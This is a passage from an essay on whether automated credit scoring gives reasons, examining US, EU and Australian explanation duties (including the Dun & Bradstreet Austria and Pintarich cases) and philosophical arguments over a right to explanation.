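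SmartCredit doesn't award points for each factor, so the bank would first need a post hoc method to divide up the score, and different methods may divide it differently. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, said in a circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific reasons. The Bureau can withdraw the circular, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, neither of which makes an exception for opaque models.

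### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, fully automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the particular decision. The EU Court of Justice answered much of the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated them a poor risk. When the customer asked how the rating was produced, the agency cited trade secrets.

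The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

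By this standard, the bank did not meet its duty by showing Lucie 150,000 weights. Suppose that it lends to people who score 620 or more. It could write:

> A computer program calculated your score from your financial history and your social media activity, using patterns it had learned from past assessments. You scored 550. Without the late payments on your credit card, you would have scored 640 and we would have approved the loan.

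Again the bank attributes no motive to SmartCredit. The Court's word "principles" fits a points system better than a neural network, so the last sentence is probably the most useful thing the bank can offer. The right is also meant to help people contest decisions. Lucie could reply that she was 22 when she missed those payments and has missed none since. That is an argument about normative reasons, but the bank can explain the score this way without showing that such old payments ought to count.

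In an earlier case, about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. It did not matter whether anyone at the agency had made up their mind about the applicant.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scorers. The person affected can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it matters most when a person makes the decision with a model's help. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for systems like credit scorers to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so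 it is less clear when borrowers can start to rely on it.

If the article applied to Lucie, the bank might write:

> SmartCredit gave you a score of 550. We refuse all applicants who score below 620, and no employee reviewed your file. Your late credit card payments lowered the score the most.

The second sentence gives the *bank's* motivating reason, and the third gives an explanatory reason for the score. It is unclear whether the "main elements of the decision" include the explanatory reason. If they don't, Lucie would learn less than an American borrower.

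### A letter that was not a decision

None of these rules requires anyone to have thought about Lucie's application. Australian judges have disagreed about whether there can be a decision without such thought. The leading case is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. In early December 2014, Pintarich discussed the debt by phone with an officer, Ian Celantano. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich had to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing to show his bank.

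Celantano typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter that he didn't read before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on the last day. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed the interest, and in May 2016 it cancelled only part of that interest. Pintarich argued that the office had no power to do this because it had already decided the matter in December 2014.

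All three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, nevertheless ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The letter was the manifestation, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he mistakenly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. He had concluded only that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but they thought such a situation would seldom arise.

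Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that a court's order is a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, gets back with a mistake in it, and signs without checking. For Kerr, whether there was a decision depended on whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He added that the law's conception of a decision had to take account of technology, because some or all of an agency's decision process can now happen without human mental input.

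The comparison with dictation isn't perfect. Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* reports the explanation that the system did not let the officer change the wording or the calculation of interest. But this hardly helps the tax office, which had chosen the system.

### Pintarich and the no-reasons argument

The majority's reasoning is close to premise 2. On their view, there is no decision unless someone has mentally reached a conclusion, just as, under premise 2, acting for a consideration depends on an agent's attitudes. Hieronymi's account gives the same result, because Celantano left the question of the interest open and so can't have taken anything to settle it.

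However, the case does not support premise 3. The missing mental process was the officer's, and nobody suggested that the software had reached its own conclusion. The software filled in a template, so it was more like the clerk's printed card than SmartCredit. The judges had no reason to consider whether a trained model could have a mental process.

Kerr's dissent doesn't contradict either premise. He thought that a machine's output could be a decision, but he did not claim that the machine treats any consideration as favouring the outcome. A defender of the no-reasons argument can therefore agree with him that SmartCredit decided Lucie's application in the legal sense, and maintain that it had no motivating reason for doing so. Like Brandom's account of giving reasons, Kerr's view allows people to hold a speaker to what it has said, whatever was going on inside it.

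The majority's test could have odd results for fully automated decisions. If a government housing agency used SmartCredit to refuse Lucie a loan, the refusal would not be a decision, because no official had reached a conclusion about her, and she might have nothing for a court to set aside. The majority left some room to avoid this result by accepting that their general statement might not suit every issue. They discussed a case in which a council, by approving one polo tournament on a beach, had also refused a rival tournament at the same time and place, even though it had not considered the refusal separately.

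On 17 October 2018, Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity to reconsider what a decision is. Parliament has often avoided that question by legislating that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions that authorised computers to decide on behalf of the responsible officer. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, now advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation.

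According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, a 2026 bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming "a state of mind". The drafters more probably meant to give a computer's output the same legal effect as an official's state of mind than to say that computers literally have one, which would contradict premise 3. The law similarly treats a company as a person. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the bill would allow ministers to automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement, and would make those decisions harder to review.

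Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. It would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require them to explain automated decisions to the people affected, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

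A more modest duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains that organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate and what kinds of personal information they use. Lucie's bank could comply with a general statement:

> We use a computer program to decide mortgage applications. It uses applicants' financial history and social media activity.

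This gives no reason of any kind for her refusal, though it might have made her think twice about handing over her passwords.

### Why anyone is owed an explanation

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* asks what such duties are for. Taylor thinks explanations can help people see how an institution treats them, check whether it treats them fairly, plan what to do next and notice harm to society. The American notice may be enough to help an applicant plan, but an applicant checking for fairness also needs to know why a factor made a difference. In Taylor's example, a bank tells someone that it refused her a mortgage because she lacked a long loan history. The bank might care about loan history because it shows how responsibly people use credit, or only because it is correlated with wealth, which would be less fair.

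Taylor concludes that some of these aims call for a reason explanation. But she doubts that it is coherent to ask an automated system for its motivations, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on you. If she is correct, a right to explanation would sometimes require something nobody can provide. It would also place a heavy burden on institutions, which would have to reveal far more about their decisions than bank managers ever did. This is why she prefers to judge automated decisions by their outcomes.

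Her example doesn't show that anyone needs the *system's* motives. Whether loan history predicts repayment among people of similar wealth is a fact about borrowers that the bank can check in its records. Why the bank chose to use loan history is a question about the bank's motives. Taylor allows that a system might have reasons "by proxy" from the company that uses it, but notes that companies usually keep these secret. The law can address that secrecy, but it can't give a model motives.

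Some philosophers think the right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether a machine made the decision. If a doctor phones a patient to say he needs heart surgery and explains nothing more, the patient is as badly placed to decide what to do as if a program had told him. On this view, institutions owe people an explanation when a decision seriously affects their lives, they can't plan sensibly without one, and someone is responsible for providing it. This fits the American credit rules, which apply whether a person or a program assessed the applicant. When a program is used, there is always somebody to ask, because people chose to use it. But their reasons for choosing it don't explain an individual result.

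Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that, in most cases, people have no right to an explanation of automated decisions. They say the most plausible versions of this right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of comparable policies in social science. They accept that an explanation is occasionally the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

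Lucie's could be one of those cases. If the late payments in her file belonged to another customer, an audit of SmartCredit's overall accuracy would not reveal it, but she would know at once that something was wrong if she received a notice that mentioned late payments. Even if few files contain such mistakes, the bank can't know in advance which ones do, so to catch them it would have to explain every refusal. In lending, where a notice can be a sentence or two, that seems a reasonable burden. Karlan and Kugelberg have a stronger case where explanations are more burdensome or where the people affected can't spot an error.

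Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern others owe explanations primarily to the whole political community. He sees this duty as complementing the individual right that Kate Vredenburgh defends in *The Right to Explanation*. In one example, a town appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret random process and keeps no record of their names. None of them can show that they have authority, so the town has failed to give them any. Lazar infers that power is legitimate only if a reasonably competent citizen can find out who exercises it and by what rules.

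Lazar wants the powerful to disclose the rules they apply, the data they rely on, whether a small change in the data would reverse a result, and who was responsible for what. These disclosures don't require a technical account of how a model works. He also thinks citizens need to know the reasons for action of those they authorise to act in their name. These are motivating reasons, but they belong to people. A private bank doesn't act in the public's name as a government agency does, so this last demand may not apply to Lucie's bank. But a public lender that used SmartCredit would have to explain why its officials thought an applicant's Facebook "likes" were proper evidence of whether she would repay a loan.
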